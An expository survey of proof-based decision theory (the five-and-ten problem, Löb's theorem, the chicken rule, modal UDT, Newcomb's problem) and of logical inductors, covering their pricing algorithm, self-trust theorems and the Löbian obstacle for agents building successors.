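Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. A more even-handed agent would find a payoff for each action and take the action with the higher payoff. Whether this agent goes wrong depends on the order of its search. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) works out this dependence in detail.

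Suppose the agent checks possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. For the 5 it tries a payoff of 5 first, and for the 10 it tries a payoff of 0 first. If PA proved that the agent does not take the 10, it would also prove "if the agent takes the 10, U pays 0". The agent would then record 5 for the 5 and 0 for the 10, and would take the 5. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that the agent does not take the 10, then the agent does not take the 10". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the 10, so the agent takes the 5.

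A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that such arguments treat "PA proves this sentence" and "the agent's search finds a proof of it" as interchangeable. Benson-Tilsen marks two steps in his own derivation where this distinction matters and says they are not always valid. If they were, the same reasoning would prove that the agent takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent. The steps are valid when the agent knows enough about its own search order, and he closes the remaining gap by giving the agent a halting oracle. The objection therefore shows that fewer agents fall into the trap, but some still do.

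Searching for short proofs first may help in this universe, where the honest proofs are very short, but spurious proofs can be short too. In a 2012 post, Slepnev considers adding a long computation to the branch that yields 10. An honest proof then has to trace the whole computation, while a spurious proof can ignore it and stay about as short as before. If the long branch yielded 0 instead, the agent might take the right action for a spurious reason.

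The agent could also avoid the trap by evaluating other programs in its place. For example, it could use PA to prove what U returns when the agent is replaced by a program that simply takes the 10, and the result would be correct. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this gives the right evaluations, but he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction. Replacing the agent with another program requires knowing every place where the agent, or something equivalent to it, occurs in the universe.

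### The chicken rule and best-first search

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair that became known as the chicken rule: take an action at once if you prove that you will not take it. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built an agent around it:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. For each action, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if the agent takes this action, U pays u".
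3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

If PA is sound, step 1 never produces an action. A proof that the agent does not take some action would make the agent take it, and PA would have proved something false. So PA has no such proof for any action, which rules out the spurious counterfactuals. Suppose PA proved "if the agent takes the 10, U pays 0". PA also proves from U's code that U pays 10 in that case, so it would prove that the agent does not take the 10, which is impossible. Step 2 can therefore find only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes the 10.

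Benson-Tilsen lists three reasons to be dissatisfied with this repair: the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code, and the rule does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. The rule fails in the Troll Bridge problem, which has its own section below.

The other repair changes only the order of the search. The agent starts with the best possible outcome and looks for an action that provably leads to it, turning to worse outcomes only if it finds none. Suppose PA proved that the agent would not take the 10. PA would then also prove "if the agent takes the 10, it gets the best outcome", again because the "if" part is false. The agent can therefore find a spurious proof in favor of an untaken action before any spurious proof against it.

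The two repairs are closely related. Benson-Tilsen proved that an agent of his kind is guaranteed the best available payoff, whatever the true payoffs are, if and only if it orders its search so that, for every action, it asks about the highest possible payoff first. He regards this as a form of playing chicken, and as some evidence that agents which know all the logical consequences of their beliefs must restrict their self-knowledge. He sees this as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty.

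### Modal UDT

The agents in these papers are based on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility given that its algorithm follows that policy. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent observes nothing before it acts, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action.

Slepnev later restated the proof-based version in provability logic, writing as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. (The post carries a 2017 date, but readers were already discussing it in November 2014.) In the simplest case there is one sentence A about the agent's action and one sentence O about the outcome, which the agent wants to be true. The rule is

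A ↔ □(A → O).

The agent makes A true if PA proves that A implies O, and otherwise makes A false, so A ↔ □(A → O). Since A occurs on the right side only inside a □, the modal fixed-point theorem gives a unique solution in each of the following cases.

| How the outcome depends on the action | Solution for A | Settled value of A | Settled value of O |
|---|---|---|---|
| O is always true | ⊤ | true | true |
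| O is always false | □⊥ | false | false |
| O is equivalent to A | ⊤ | true | true |
| O is equivalent to ¬A | □⊥ | false | true |

O is true wherever the agent's choice can make it true. In the last row, for example, A → ¬A is equivalent to ¬A, so the rule becomes A ↔ □¬A. This makes A true at level 0 and false at every higher level, so the agent settles on A being false, as it should.

With more actions and outcomes, the rule is the best-first search. Rank the outcomes from best to worst, fix any order for the actions, and proceed as follows:

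1. Consider the best outcome.
2. Go through the actions in order. If PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome occurs", take the action and stop.
3. If no action passes, consider the next-best outcome and repeat step 2.
4. If no outcomes are left, take a default action.

This is proof-based decision theory, or modal UDT. In Slepnev's equivalent version, the agent collects every provable statement that an action leads to an outcome, then picks the action with the best outcome. The rule needs no separate chicken clause, and the level-by-level method determines what the agent does.

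### Running the rule on the five-and-ten problem

To make the test harder, suppose the agent considers the 5 before the 10. Let F be the sentence "the agent takes the 5". The best outcome is 10 dollars, so the agent first checks whether PA proves "if I take the 5, I get 10". Since U pays 5 for taking the 5, PA proves this exactly when it proves that the agent does not take the 5, which is □¬F. If □¬F holds, the agent takes the 5. Otherwise, it checks whether PA proves "if I take the 10, I get 10". PA proves this directly from U's code, so the agent takes the 10. This gives F ↔ □¬F, the last row of the table above with F in place of A. F is therefore false, and the agent takes the 10.

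The statement "if I take the 10, I get 0" misled the naive agent. It concerns the worst outcome, and the search always stops before reaching that outcome.

If the agent considers the 10 first, it takes the 10 immediately, and PA proves that it does. PA then also proves the spurious counterfactual "if I take the 5, I get 10", but this does no harm because the agent is already getting 10. Fallenstein pointed out this case in a comment on a post where cousin_it had originally claimed that such statements are unprovable. The correct claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or proves no spurious counterfactuals.

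### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969. A reliable predictor has placed two boxes in front of an agent, who can take both boxes or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The argument for taking both is that the predictor has already filled the boxes, so both together always contain $1,000 more than the second alone. The argument for taking only the second is that agents who do so leave with $1,000,000, while agents who take both leave with $1,000.

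Slepnev's 2011 post writes the problem as a program called the universe. The universe runs the agent once to decide what goes into the second box and again to find out which boxes the agent takes. Both calls run the same agent program, so they give the same answer, and PA therefore proves from the universe's code alone that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000.

Modal UDT can start from all four sums the boxes might seem to offer: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. Let B be the statement "the agent takes both boxes", and suppose the agent considers taking one box before it considers taking both.

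1. PA proves "if I take one box, I get $1,001,000" only if it proves that the agent does not take one box. This condition is □B. If it holds, the agent takes one box.
2. PA proves "if I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000" only if it proves that the agent does not take both. This condition is □¬B. If it holds and the condition in step 1 fails, the agent takes both.
3. If both conditions fail, the agent turns to $1,000,000. PA proves that taking one box leads to it, and the agent takes one box.

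The agent takes both boxes only in step 2, so B ↔ ¬□B ∧ □¬B.

| Sentence | Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settled action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the 5 | F ↔ □¬F | true | false | false | false | takes the 10 |
| The agent takes both boxes | B ↔ ¬□B ∧ □¬B | false | true | false | false | takes one box |

The agent leaves with $1,000,000. Nobody had to tell it that the predictor was running a copy of it, because the rule automatically treats any program provably equivalent to the agent's own as a copy, as Abram Demski noted in another comment on cousin_it's post. Slepnev says the same proof works for a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical players.

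This will not persuade someone who favors taking both boxes. They can accept that agents who take both get $1,000 and still deny that the agent should choose on that basis, since its choice does not cause the predictor to fill the box. Modal UDT contributes a precise rule that recommends taking one box and does not assume that the action affects the past.

### Decision problems as formulas

These two successes could be due to well-chosen examples. To prove a general result, Fallenstein defined decision problems and decision theories as formulas of provability logic.

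A *modal decision problem* with m actions and n outcomes is a list of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), one for each outcome, where a is a list of m sentences and the i-th sentence means that the agent takes action i. GL must prove that exactly one outcome occurs. A *modal decision theory* is a list of formulas T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), one for each action, where u is the list of outcome sentences. GL must prove that the agent takes exactly one action.

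Only the decision theory's variables have to appear inside a □. The universe may run the agent, as in Newcomb's problem, but the agent has to reason about the universe by proof, so the two don't end up simulating each other forever. With this restriction, the fixed-point theorem guarantees that every decision theory takes a definite action in every decision problem and gets a definite outcome.

Some problems are unfair. If a universe pays $1,000,000 to programs written in BASIC and nothing to the rest, an agent's failure to win the money does not show that it chose badly. In a fair problem, the outcome depends only on the action taken and not on how the agent arrived at it. A decision problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves this:

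GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Here a and b describe two agents, and ↔ compares the lists entry by entry. If the agents act alike, they get the same outcome.

A problem automatically satisfies this condition if the agent's action never appears inside a □. The five-and-ten problem and Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem both do, because their universes run the agent. A problem can fail the condition if its predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do. For example, one agent might always take one box, while another takes one box if PA is consistent and both boxes otherwise. Both agents take one box, but PA proves this only of the first, so the predictor fills the box for the first agent and leaves it empty for the second.

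### The optimality results

**Optimality theorem (Fallenstein).** For every provably extensional decision problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom, gets the best outcome any agent can get in that problem.

To prove this, note that each action has one true outcome, since the problem is extensional. Let φ be the sentence that lists each action with its true outcome, and let "the best action" be the first action, in the agent's order, whose true outcome is the best available.

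1. From φ and extensionality, the system proves "if I take the best action, I get the best available outcome". The search therefore stops there at the latest.
2. Suppose it stops earlier, at some action and some outcome. The agent takes that action. The system has proved that the action leads to that outcome and, being sound, proves only truths, so the outcome occurs.
3. The search goes from best to worst, so this outcome is at least as good as the best available one. No agent can do better than the best available outcome, so the agent gets exactly that.

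Because of step 2, spurious proofs do no damage here. The agent acts on the first proof it finds, which makes the proof's "if" part true, so the proof describes what really happens.

The theorem depends on more than φ giving the agent the answer. The naive agent in the five-and-ten problem would still fail with this extra axiom, because the argument from Löb's theorem works just as well in the stronger system. φ also need not contain the answer explicitly, since Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that a sufficiently strong consistency axiom is enough for any given problem.

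The level-by-level method shows why. Once we fix the agent's action, the statement that a certain outcome occurs has no variables. If it contains n boxes, its truth value stays the same from level n onward. PA+n excludes the levels below n, so it proves the statement if true and refutes it if false. PA+n therefore proves φ by itself, provided n is at least the number of boxes in each outcome formula. The formulas for the five-and-ten problem and Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem contain no boxes, so PA is enough for both.

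In other problems the extra axioms matter. Suppose one action pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while another action pays 5. An agent that always takes the first action gets 10. Modal UDT with PA cannot prove that the first action pays 10, so it takes the second and gets 5. With PA+1 it can prove this, so it takes the first action and gets 10.

An agent that starts its proof search in a weak system and brings in stronger ones as it goes can do worse than an agent that always takes one fixed action. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives an example with payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, in which the agent fails to prove what it needs while its system is too weak to prove PA consistent.

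Fallenstein also proved a version of the theorem that compares modal UDT with any rival modal decision theory on any provably extensional problem. If modal UDT uses a sound system that can prove which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets, then modal UDT does at least as well as the rival. The proof is similar, with the rival's action in place of the best one. By extensionality, the system proves that taking the rival's action leads to the rival's outcome, so the search stops there at the latest. This version doesn't require the agent to know what every action leads to.

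In a provably extensional problem, modal UDT can therefore lose to a rival only if its proof system cannot prove which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets. The choice of proof system depends on the problem, since no single consistency axiom is strong enough for all fair problems. For any fixed decision theory, one can build a fair problem that defeats it.

### What the exact definitions make possible

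Slepnev wrote in 2011 that before the oracle model, it was hard even to say what an optimal decision was in a deterministic universe. If an agent takes one action, the statement "if it had taken another, Santa Claus would have appeared" is true, and in a computable universe it is also provable. An earlier model limited the length of proofs, but the limit was arbitrary. In the oracle model, the agent takes whichever action its formal system proves optimal, if there is one.

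Fallenstein also considered it an advantage that provability logic puts UDT and modal agents like FairBot in the same framework. Because "decision theory", "decision problem" and "fair" are all defined as properties of formulas, one can prove theorems about every decision theory of this kind at once, and can also compute individual cases. Barasz and Herreshoff had written a program for matches between modal agents, and Fallenstein and Nate Soares added modal UDT to it so that the program could compute what modal UDT does in a given problem.

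Functional decision theory, a relative of UDT due to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, lacks such definitions. It requires an agent to suppose that the mathematical function the agent computes had a different output. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate the probability of an outcome under such an impossible supposition, and they acknowledge this as the theory's main open question. An agent using modal UDT does not need the supposition, because it relies only on what PA proves to follow from each action.

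Slepnev called the resulting relation between actions and outcomes "logical causality". Demski thought the name overstated the rule's scope. To him it suggested a way to answer any question about what would follow if mathematics were different, such as if π were 3, but the rule deals only with hypotheticals that help the agent choose an action.

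## The case for logical inductors

An agent that follows modal UDT acts only on what PA proves, so it cannot use a statement that has held in a million cases but has no known proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm by which a reasoner with limited time can assign probabilities to every sentence of a formal language, including those it has neither proved nor refuted. The algorithm is designed to meet only two requirements: a computer can run it, and no bettor with limited computing power can win unlimited money from it. The other properties described here follow from these two.

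### Prices and traders

Time in this model is counted in days. A *deductive process* releases sentences day by day and never withdraws one. Dₙ is the set of sentences released by day n. In the standard example, the process is a theorem prover, and Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at its own price, so a price of 75 cents commits it to the bets that someone who assigns φ a probability of 75% would consider fair.

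A *trader* is a rule for betting against these prices. For each day n, it must produce a strategy in time polynomial in n. The strategy turns the prices through day n into orders to buy and sell shares. These orders must vary continuously with the prices, so the trader cannot switch from buying a share to selling one without passing through a price at which it does nothing.

Suppose that one day "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader buys 4 shares in the first sentence, sells 3 in the second and sells 1 in the third. It pays a net 4 × $0.90 − 3 × $0.05 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the deductive process has settled the first two sentences, the trader's shares in the first are worth $4 and it owes nothing on the second. It owes $1 on the third if Goldbach's conjecture is true,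 so its net worth is $0.53 if the conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false.

Both figures count until the deductive process settles the conjecture. An assignment of truth values to sentences is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A plausible assignment may contain contradictions that only a long proof would expose. The trader has a net worth under each plausible assignment.

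A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, taken over every day and every assignment plausible on that day, is bounded below but not above.

**Logical induction criterion.** A computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. If the deductive process released the sentence on day 10, the trader would never have risked more than $5. From then on it would gain 50 cents a day, so it would exploit the prices.

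A trader can also exploit prices on sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process has released "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible assignment. A trader that could repeat this purchase forever would exploit the prices.

The criterion allows traders to make finite profits, so a logical inductor may misprice any particular sentence for a while. The polynomial time limit on traders is not essential. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a stricter limit would give a faster but "dumber" inductor.

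### How the algorithm finds its prices

The algorithm must set prices that leave the traders no profit, but the traders' orders depend on those prices. It therefore searches for prices that the orders would not move.

Suppose there is a single trader and a single sentence. The adjusted price is the original price plus the number of shares the trader orders at that price, with sales counted as negative and the result cut off at 0 and 1. The trader's orders vary continuously with the price, so the adjusted price does too. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the adjustment leaves some price unchanged. At that price the trader orders nothing, buys at $1, or sells at $0. It cannot profit in any of these cases, because a share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0.

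For example, a trader that orders 0.6 − p shares at price p has its fixed point at 60 cents, where it orders nothing. A trader that always buys one share has its fixed point at $1. But a trader that bought one share below 50 cents and sold one at 50 cents or above would have no fixed point, because the adjustment would move every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to $0. The continuity rule excludes this trader, much as the modal fixed-point theorem excludes the formula p ↔ ¬p. The modal theorem also guarantees that the solution is unique, while Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that one exists.

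The full algorithm applies this idea to all efficient traders at once:

1. List every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and treat a program as doing nothing on days when it exceeds its limit. This list includes every efficient trader. On day n, only the first n traders take part.
2. Make a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b. Scale down the copy's trades so that it cannot lose more than b in any plausible assignment.
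3. Combine all the copies into one large trader, giving trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b).
4. Search through possible lists of prices until one leaves the combined trader a gain of at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever the truth values. Prices close enough to a fixed point have this property, so the search succeeds.

The combined trader gains at most $1 (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …). Suppose some efficient trader exploited these prices. Its losses would be bounded, so one of its copies would have a budget large enough never to restrict it. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, while all the other copies together could lose at most $2 (the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b). The combined trader's gains would then be unlimited too, which contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

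### Pricing a remote digit of π

Let φₙ be the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the position of the digit grows with n as fast as the Ackermann function. The fourth value of this function already has too many digits to write out. Writing φₙ down takes almost no time, but the deductive process settles it only long after day n.

Suppose that one in ten of these claims is true but the price of φₙ on day n stays near 15 cents. A trader that sells one share in each of 1,000 claims takes in about $150 and pays out about $100, for a profit of about $50. If the price stayed near 7 cents, a trader could buy one share in each for about $70 and collect about $100.

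This simple trader does not yet meet the definition of exploitation. Until the deductive process settles the claims, there is a plausible assignment in which every share it has sold pays out, so each sale at 15 cents puts another 85 cents at risk. To keep its losses bounded, the trader must wait for earlier claims to be settled before it sells more. It must also bet only a small part of its wealth each time, in case it meets a long run of sevens. It may then trade very rarely, but it can continue forever with no upper bound on its profits. The price of φₙ on day n must therefore tend to 10 cents. Once the deductive process settles a particular digit, the price of the claim about that digit moves to $0 or $1.

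This argument assumes that no trader can predict the remote digits of π, which Garrabrant and colleagues formalize as pseudorandomness. A sequence of decidable sentences is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if no efficient rule, even one that consults the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence in which the long-run frequency of true sentences differs from p. For any such sequence that an efficient program can write out, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p.

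Prices can be correct even if the frequency of true claims never converges to them. Suppose the claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the claims in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether a remote digit of π chosen for that block is even. A price of 50 cents is right for each claim. But after the fourth block, at least 90% of the 1,111 claims have the same truth value, and later blocks keep reversing the balance, so the frequency never settles. A stronger version of the theorem covers this case. It uses only selections that leave enough time between claims for the deductive process to settle the earlier ones, and it implies that the price tends to 50 cents.

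### What the prices guarantee

The other theorems have similar proofs: if the prices had a certain flaw, some trader could exploit it. Suppose a price falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader can buy a share each time the price is low and sell it when the price is high. It makes at least 20 cents each time and never has more than 40 cents at stake. The price of every sentence must therefore converge. (The actual proofs use continuous versions of such traders.)

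The limiting prices, written P∞, are *coherent*. Theorems have price 1, refutable sentences have price 0, and if PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their prices. A logical inductor satisfies these rules of probability only in the limit, so on any given day it can price a theorem below 1.

A logical inductor's probabilities can become accurate before the proofs arrive. This matters because an agent has to act at some finite time, so convergence in the limit is not enough. Even a much cruder method converges to the right probability for every theorem, by assigning each sentence 0 until its proof arrives and 1 afterwards.

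**Provability induction.** If an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1.

The program has to write the sentences quickly, but their proofs can be of any length. If the price of φₙ on day n were below 95 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, collect $1 and repeat.

Suppose an agent meets a new opponent each day, and the opponent on day n cooperates after a computation that takes far longer than n days. PA can prove each act of cooperation by tracing the computation, but a FairBot with a limited search would not find the proof in time. If an efficient program can write out the opponents' code, though, a logical inductor's price on day n for "opponent n cooperates" tends to 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved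 results after checking enough of them.

The prices also come to reflect logical relations between sentences that the deductive process has not yet proved or disproved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The sum of the day-n prices of "it outputs 0 on input n", "it outputs 1 on input n" and "it outputs 2 on input n" approaches 1, even when nothing yet indicates which is true. If the prices added up to 1.10, a trader could sell one share in each sentence for a total of $1.10 and later pay out $1. The prices are also calibrated. Among decidable sentences that a logical inductor prices near 80% on the day it reaches them, 80% are true in the long run, provided that this frequency converges.

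PA neither proves nor refutes some sentences, and the limiting price of each lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell toward 0. A trader could buy one share when the price was below 50 cents, another when it was below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total but would collect more and more shares. Since PA never refutes the sentence, there would always be a plausible assignment in which each share was worth $1.

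The consistency of PA is a sentence of this kind, so a logical inductor over PA never becomes certain of it, and its limiting price need not even be high. But for any computable function f, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1. The same holds for any other consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, even one much stronger than PA. If a program efficiently lists inconsistent theories, the price on day n of the claim that the nth theory is consistent tends to 0, however long its shortest proof of a contradiction is.

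A logical inductor can therefore learn some, but not all, of what PA+1 assumes as an axiom. In the earlier example, one action pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and the other pays 5. At a logical inductor's limiting prices, the first action is worth 10 times the price of PA's consistency, so its value could be less than 5. Adding PA's consistency to the deductive process solves the problem, as moving to PA+1 does for modal UDT.

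A computable method can avoid this kind of limitation only by giving up something else. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that a computably approximable method that is at least weakly coherent and avoids certainty about unsettled sentences cannot become certain of every general statement that holds in all its instances.

### A sentence about its own price

PA can express facts about computations, so it has sentences about a logical inductor's prices, and the inductor prices these sentences too. One such sentence states that the price of φₙ on day n lies between two bounds. The price of this sentence on day n tends to 1 if φₙ's price is inside the bounds by some margin, and to 0 if it is outside them by some margin. The margin may shrink toward zero over time. The guarantee does not apply when φₙ's price is extremely close to a bound, and this exception prevents a paradox.

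By the diagonal lemma there is, for each n, a sentence χₙ such that

PA ⊢ χₙ ↔ (Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8).

χₙ amounts to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is 70 cents, χₙ is true, and a buyer gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, χₙ is false, and a seller gains 90 cents. Trading therefore pushes the price up when it is below 80 cents and down when it is above. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price tends to 80 cents.

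The price comes so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profitably predict which side it will fall on. Suppose it falls just below 80 cents on a fraction q of the days. A trader that buys one share every day gains about 20 cents on those days and loses about 80 cents on the others, so its average gain in dollars is

0.2q − 0.8(1 − q) = q − 0.8.

A trader that sells every day gets the opposite result. The only case in which neither trader makes money is q = 0.8, when χₙ is true on 80% of days and a price of 80 cents is calibrated. The theorem guarantees that the running frequency of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the exact price and check whether χₙ was true.

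An agent that consults a logical inductor about its own actions is in a similar position, since the inductor's prices help determine what the agent does.

### The Löbian obstacle and self-trust

An agent that builds a successor has to rely on conclusions it has not checked itself. Suppose an agent that reasons in PA builds a successor that takes an action b only if PA proves G(b), the statement that b is good enough. Before switching the successor on, the agent wants to prove that every action the successor takes will be good enough.

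1. From the successor's code, the agent can prove "if the successor takes b, then □G(b)".
2. To conclude that b is good enough, the agent also needs □G(b) → G(b).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □G(b) → G(b) only if PA already proves G(b).

The agent can therefore endorse the successor's proof about b only if PA proves G(b) itself. It cannot give the successor general approval to act on whatever PA proves, even though a successor is most useful in situations its designer did not foresee. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, remains even for someone who is certain that every theorem of PA is true.

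A stronger system only postpones the problem. An agent that reasons in PA plus every sentence of the form □A → A, where □ still means provability in PA, can approve a successor that reasons in PA. But Löb's theorem also applies to the stronger system, so the agent cannot approve a successor that uses the same system as itself. Each generation would have to reason in a weaker system than the one before.

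Human mathematicians usually trust their future reasoning without running into this difficulty. Logical inductors have a similar kind of trust, in terms of probability instead of proof. One part of this trust is that an inductor's price today matches its expected later price. For instance, if it gives a 25% probability to a later price of 90 cents and a 75% probability to a later price of 10 cents, today's price should be 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10 = 30 cents. For any efficiently written sequence of sentences, the gap between today's price and the expected later price tends to zero.

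A second theorem concerns the probability of a sentence given that its later price will be high. Let f(n) be a day after day n, and let p be a threshold such as 0.95. The theorem states that

Eₙ(φₙ × I) ≳ p × Eₙ(I).

Here Eₙ is the expected value at the prices of day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The factor I is 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most p, rises steadily to 1 over a small margin above p, and is 1 at any higher price. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right side tends to zero as n grows. Roughly, today's probability of φₙ, given that its later price will be above 95 cents, is at least 95%, even if its current price is low.

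A logical inductor can assign a high probability to a sentence, conditional on later assigning it a high probability. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because it is weaker than what the PA agent needed, which was a proof that whatever its future self proves is true. A consistent system like PA cannot prove that in general.

The gradual rise of I is necessary because of sentences like χₙ. Let φₙ be "the price of φₙ on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so a strict rule that gave φₙ a probability of at least 50% in that case would be wrong. But the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, so even when it is slightly above, I is close to 0 and the inequality still holds. The inductor therefore does not trust its later prices when a paradoxical sentence makes them misleading.

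These theorems are about an inductor's own future prices. They do not guarantee that a successor running a different algorithm will price sentences well, or that the agent's future self will use good prices to choose actions its present self would approve of.

### Why researchers moved to logical inductors

Provability logic lets an agent distinguish only between statements that PA proves and statements that it does not. Levine points out that limiting the length of the proof search does not remove this division, since a bounded FairBot responds only to whether it finds a proof within its limit. A logical inductor can assign the sentence "my opponent cooperates" a probability of 90% today and revise it tomorrow, while the search for a proof continues.

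Another reason was computability. A real computer can run the ideal modal agents only with a limit on proof length. The definition of a logical inductor already accounts for limited computing power, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an ordinary program can satisfy it.

Logical inductors can learn from observations as well as about mathematics. To represent observations, we can add a sequence of new symbols to the language, about which PA has no axioms. The limiting prices then give every possible sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the *universal semimeasure* gives it. The universal semimeasure is an idealized predictor, based on Ray Solomonoff's work, that favors simple patterns and does at least about as well as any computable predictor. Its probabilities are uncomputable, but a logical inductor computes prices that converge to these limits.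 An agent can therefore use one set of prices for its uncertainty about both what its world is like and what follows from that.

These features let researchers write down agents that use a logical inductor to model the world. In some cases, such agents learn reasonable beliefs about their own actions, other agents' actions and the effects of both. Work on matches between modal agents had not produced a deeply useful definition of the best modal agent, and provability logic allowed less than logical inductors do. MIRI moved its work on decision theory to logical inductors and came to use the matches mainly to illustrate a few basic ideas.

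### Choosing actions at a logical inductor's prices

An agent needs to compare what each of its actions would lead to, and conditional prices provide a way to do this. The price of φ given ψ is

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ).

On early days this ratio can exceed 1. If the price of "φ and ψ" is 12 cents and the price of ψ is 1 cent, the ratio is 12. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap the conditional price at 1, and they set it to 1 when the price of ψ is 0. They prove that the prices conditional on a fixed sentence ψ form a logical inductor for PA with ψ as an extra axiom.

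Expected values come from prices as well. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that PA can define, such as the output of a long computation. On day n its expected value is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)].

Suppose an agent will receive either $5 or $10, and let X be the payoff in units of $10, so X is 0.5 or 1. Let q be the price of "X is 1". On day 10, if the prices reflect what the agent knows, the first five terms in the brackets are each 1 and the last five are each q. The expected value is 0.5 + 0.5q, or $5 + $5q, as it should be. Replacing each price with a conditional price gives a conditional expectation.

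Let Aₙ be the agent's action on day n and Uₙ its utility on that day. Both are outputs of programs, and the program for Uₙ may run the agent.

**Logical inductor decision theory (LIDT).** On day n, take the action a with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a).

To follow this rule, the agent computes the day's prices, calculates the conditional expectation for each action and takes the action with the highest value. It does not have to simulate its opponent or prove anything about its own choice.

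In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose the price of "my opponent cooperates" is 90 cents conditional on the agent cooperating and 20 cents conditional on it defecting. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The agent therefore cooperates without any proof of what its opponent will do, whereas a FairBot that found no proof would defect.

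In Newcomb's problem, modal UDT takes one box because it can prove that the predictor runs a copy of it. Suppose an LIDT agent knows only the predictor's track record, and its prices put the chance of a correct prediction at 99% whichever choice it makes. The expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking one box and $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

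These examples assume reasonable conditional prices, which the theorem about conditioning does not guarantee for LIDT. That theorem covers a condition that stays the same from day to day, or a growing list of conditions. LIDT conditions on a new sentence each day for each action, and the sentences for the actions it does not take are false. Conditional prices are calculated by dividing by the price of taking the action, so if that price is very low, small errors in the prices can change the result a lot. If that price is 0, every outcome has a conditional price of 1, much as every conditional about an untaken action is true in classical logic. LIDT can therefore misjudge actions that it never takes.

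### Guarantees without a deadline

The theorems describe what happens as n tends to infinity and do not bound how long an agent must wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days, such as setting every price to 0 on day 23, never affects whether a sequence is a logical inductor. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about an agent's decisions on any particular day, or in its first trillion days.

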